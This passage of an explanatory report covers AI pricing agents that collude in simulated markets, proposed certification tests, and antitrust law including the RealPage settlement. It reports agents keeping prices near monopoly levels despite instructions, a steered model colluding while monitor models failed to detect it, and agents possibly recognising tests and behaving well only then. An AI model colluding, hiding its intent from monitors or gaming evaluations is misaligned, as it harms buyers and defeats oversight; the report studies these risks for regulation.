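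Penalties failed in another experiment. In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), a language model acting as a "warden" could fine two sellers that used a small version of DeepSeek-R1. The sellers' extra profit fell only from 44% to 39% of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit, a change well within the margin of error. The fines took a few percent of profit, compared with at least 35% of a round's profit in *Institutional AI*. But the hidden penalty worked even though it also averaged less than 5% of profit by the end, when prices were close to competitive. The two penalties that worked followed a fixed formula, so sellers may respond better to consistent fines than to a language model's judgment.

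All these rules also need an enforcer. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes systems that one organisation controls, shared platforms whose members accept common rules, and open environments with no central authority. A marketplace could fine or suspend sellers, as in these experiments. On the open internet, there may be nobody who can see every seller's output or exclude an agent that breaks the rules.

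### Mechanism cards

Marketplace builders also have to choose which commitment devices to offer. Tewolde proposes a "mechanism card" for each device, based on the documents that AI companies publish about their models. The card would list the device's requirements, its theoretical guarantees, the version the developers tested, how well it performed and any safety failures they saw.

A card for contracts could report the high scores from the experiments by Tewolde and colleagues, but it would have to leave the effect on outsiders blank. A platform's operators who saw only the scores might offer contracts to sellers without realizing that the sellers could use them to form a cartel. A card can't prevent this, but the blank entry would make the missing test easier to notice.

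### Certifying agents before they set prices

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents* goes further, arguing that agents that reason step by step should need a certificate before they make market decisions. Its main evidence is that neither a firm's instructions nor an agent's written reasoning reveals whether the agent will collude.

When the researchers told the small DeepSeek model to maximize profit and avoid collusion, the average price rose from 1.67 to 1.90, close to the monopoly price of 1.93. Buyers were worse off, and the sellers also earned less because they priced badly. Similar instructions worked better on GPT-5.4, so the failure may partly reflect the small model's limited ability.

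The researchers then altered the model's internal activity as it wrote, which raised its extra profit from 1% of the monopoly gap to 78%. Another language model read the sellers' reasoning and put the chance that they were colluding at between 32% and 34% throughout. Six other models also failed to detect the change. A regulator who read the agents' reasoning would therefore have learned little about their prices.

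An agent would earn the proposed certificate by pricing close to the competitive level in simulated markets against many kinds of rival, including collusive ones. The tests would stay private and change often. The pricing requirement would also exclude agents that overcharge by mistake. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* argues that such mistakes need a different remedy from an enforced cartel, so a failed test should lead to an investigation of its cause. Changing the approved prompt or retraining the agent would void the certificate.

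The paper answers four objections:

- **The experiments are artificial.** It replies that real markets have stable competitors and predictable demand, which make collusion easier. But real markets can also have more sellers and a wider mix of models, and in Lee's experiments, markets with four different models were close to competitive.
- **People may lawfully follow each other's prices.** The paper replies that the law tolerates this only because people find it hard to sustain high prices without talking, and that AI agents may not.
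- **Existing law is enough.** It replies that the law relies on evidence of intent or agreement, which these agents don't leave.
- **Technical fixes or competition will solve the problem.** It replies that collusion survived randomness and explicit instructions, and that firms have little reason to reject a tool that raises their profits.

An agent might also recognize the test and behave well only during it. The paper compares this to Volkswagen cars that detected emissions tests and polluted more on the road. It suggests checking the model's internal activity for signs of such recognition.

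Certification would need another test for agents that can sign binding contracts. An agent that sells 30 units without a contract may still accept one that limits all three sellers to 20. The test market would have to offer both contracts like this and useful ones like the shared depot. If it offered only the first kind, an agent that refused every contract would pass even though it couldn't cooperate.

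### What the law counts as an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US competition law, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. Courts condemn price fixing between competitors outright, but weigh the benefits and harms of many other agreements. They would therefore treat the three sellers' output contract much more harshly than their agreement to share a depot, even though both are binding agreements between competitors.

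A smart contract that fines members for selling more than 20 units is still an agreement, and so is an exchange of emails in which two firms' agents settle on a minimum price. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents* notes that tacit collusion, where firms keep prices high without an explicit deal, is largely legal in the world's major economies. Agents that only watch each other's prices may therefore cause the same harm without breaking the law. The law is strongest against cartels that use binding contracts, as long as those contracts are discovered.

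A firm can't escape liability just because an algorithm made the decision, according to a PYMNTS summary of an article by Prompers, Ford and Plötz of the law firm Linklaters. They expect regulators to ask whether the firm could have predicted or prevented the result. On this view, a firm is responsible for its agent's agreements, but it is still unclear whether parallel pricing by two agents counts as an agreement. A 2025 California law, Assembly Bill 325, makes such cases easier to bring by protecting plaintiffs who allege collusion without direct evidence of a conspiracy.

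### RealPage and the right to reject a price

The best-known US case concerns RealPage, a company whose software recommends rents to landlords. The Department of Justice (2025) accused it of collecting sensitive data from competing landlords and of monopolizing the market for such software. In a July 2026 filing about Willow Bridge, one of the landlords, the Department argued that landlords had agreed with RealPage to align their pricing when they licensed software that used their rivals' private data and understood its likely effect. On this theory, landlords can take part in an unlawful agreement without talking to each other. The theory would not clearly cover three sellers that happen to use the same language model but don't pool data.

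No court has confirmed the theory behind these settlements. A federal judge approved the government's settlement with RealPage in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). RealPage admitted no wrongdoing, and North Carolina's own case was still active then (WSOC-TV, *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active*). In October, another federal judge gave final approval to about $360 million in settlements between landlords and renters (Monterose, 2026, *Judge Gives Final OK To $360M In RealPage Class Deals*). The defendants in that case denied wrongdoing.

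The government's settlement with RealPage restricts the data and the software. RealPage may train its models on private data only if the data is at least 12 months old, according to National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit*. According to a summary by PolicyRisk, landlords must also be able to reject or override any recommended price. The software may accept recommendations automatically only within limits that each landlord sets, and any limits on price changes must apply equally to increases and decreases. A monitor will check compliance for three years, and possibly up to 18 months more.

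The right to reject a price matters because automatic acceptance works like a commitment. Suppose three sellers use the same software, and it recommends that each sell 20 units. The cartel is stable if they have all bound themselves to accept. But if each can override the recommendation, each has a reason to cheat, because it can gain 400 by selling 40 units instead. RISMedia reports that the government had claimed RealPage pushed landlords to accept its recommendations automatically.

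But sellers that meet repeatedly may follow the recommendations anyway. Suppose they choose their output every month and can detect cheating only from year-old data. A seller would still follow the recommendations if it valued a profit one year away at 57% or more of the same profit today. Most firms value next year's profit more highly than that, so old data and a right to override may not be enough to break up a patient cartel. In *RealPage, DOJ, and the New "Rules" of Algorithmic Rent Pricing*, the law firm Taft expects landlords to carry on mostly as before. The right to reject a high rent belongs to the landlords rather than to the tenants who would pay it.
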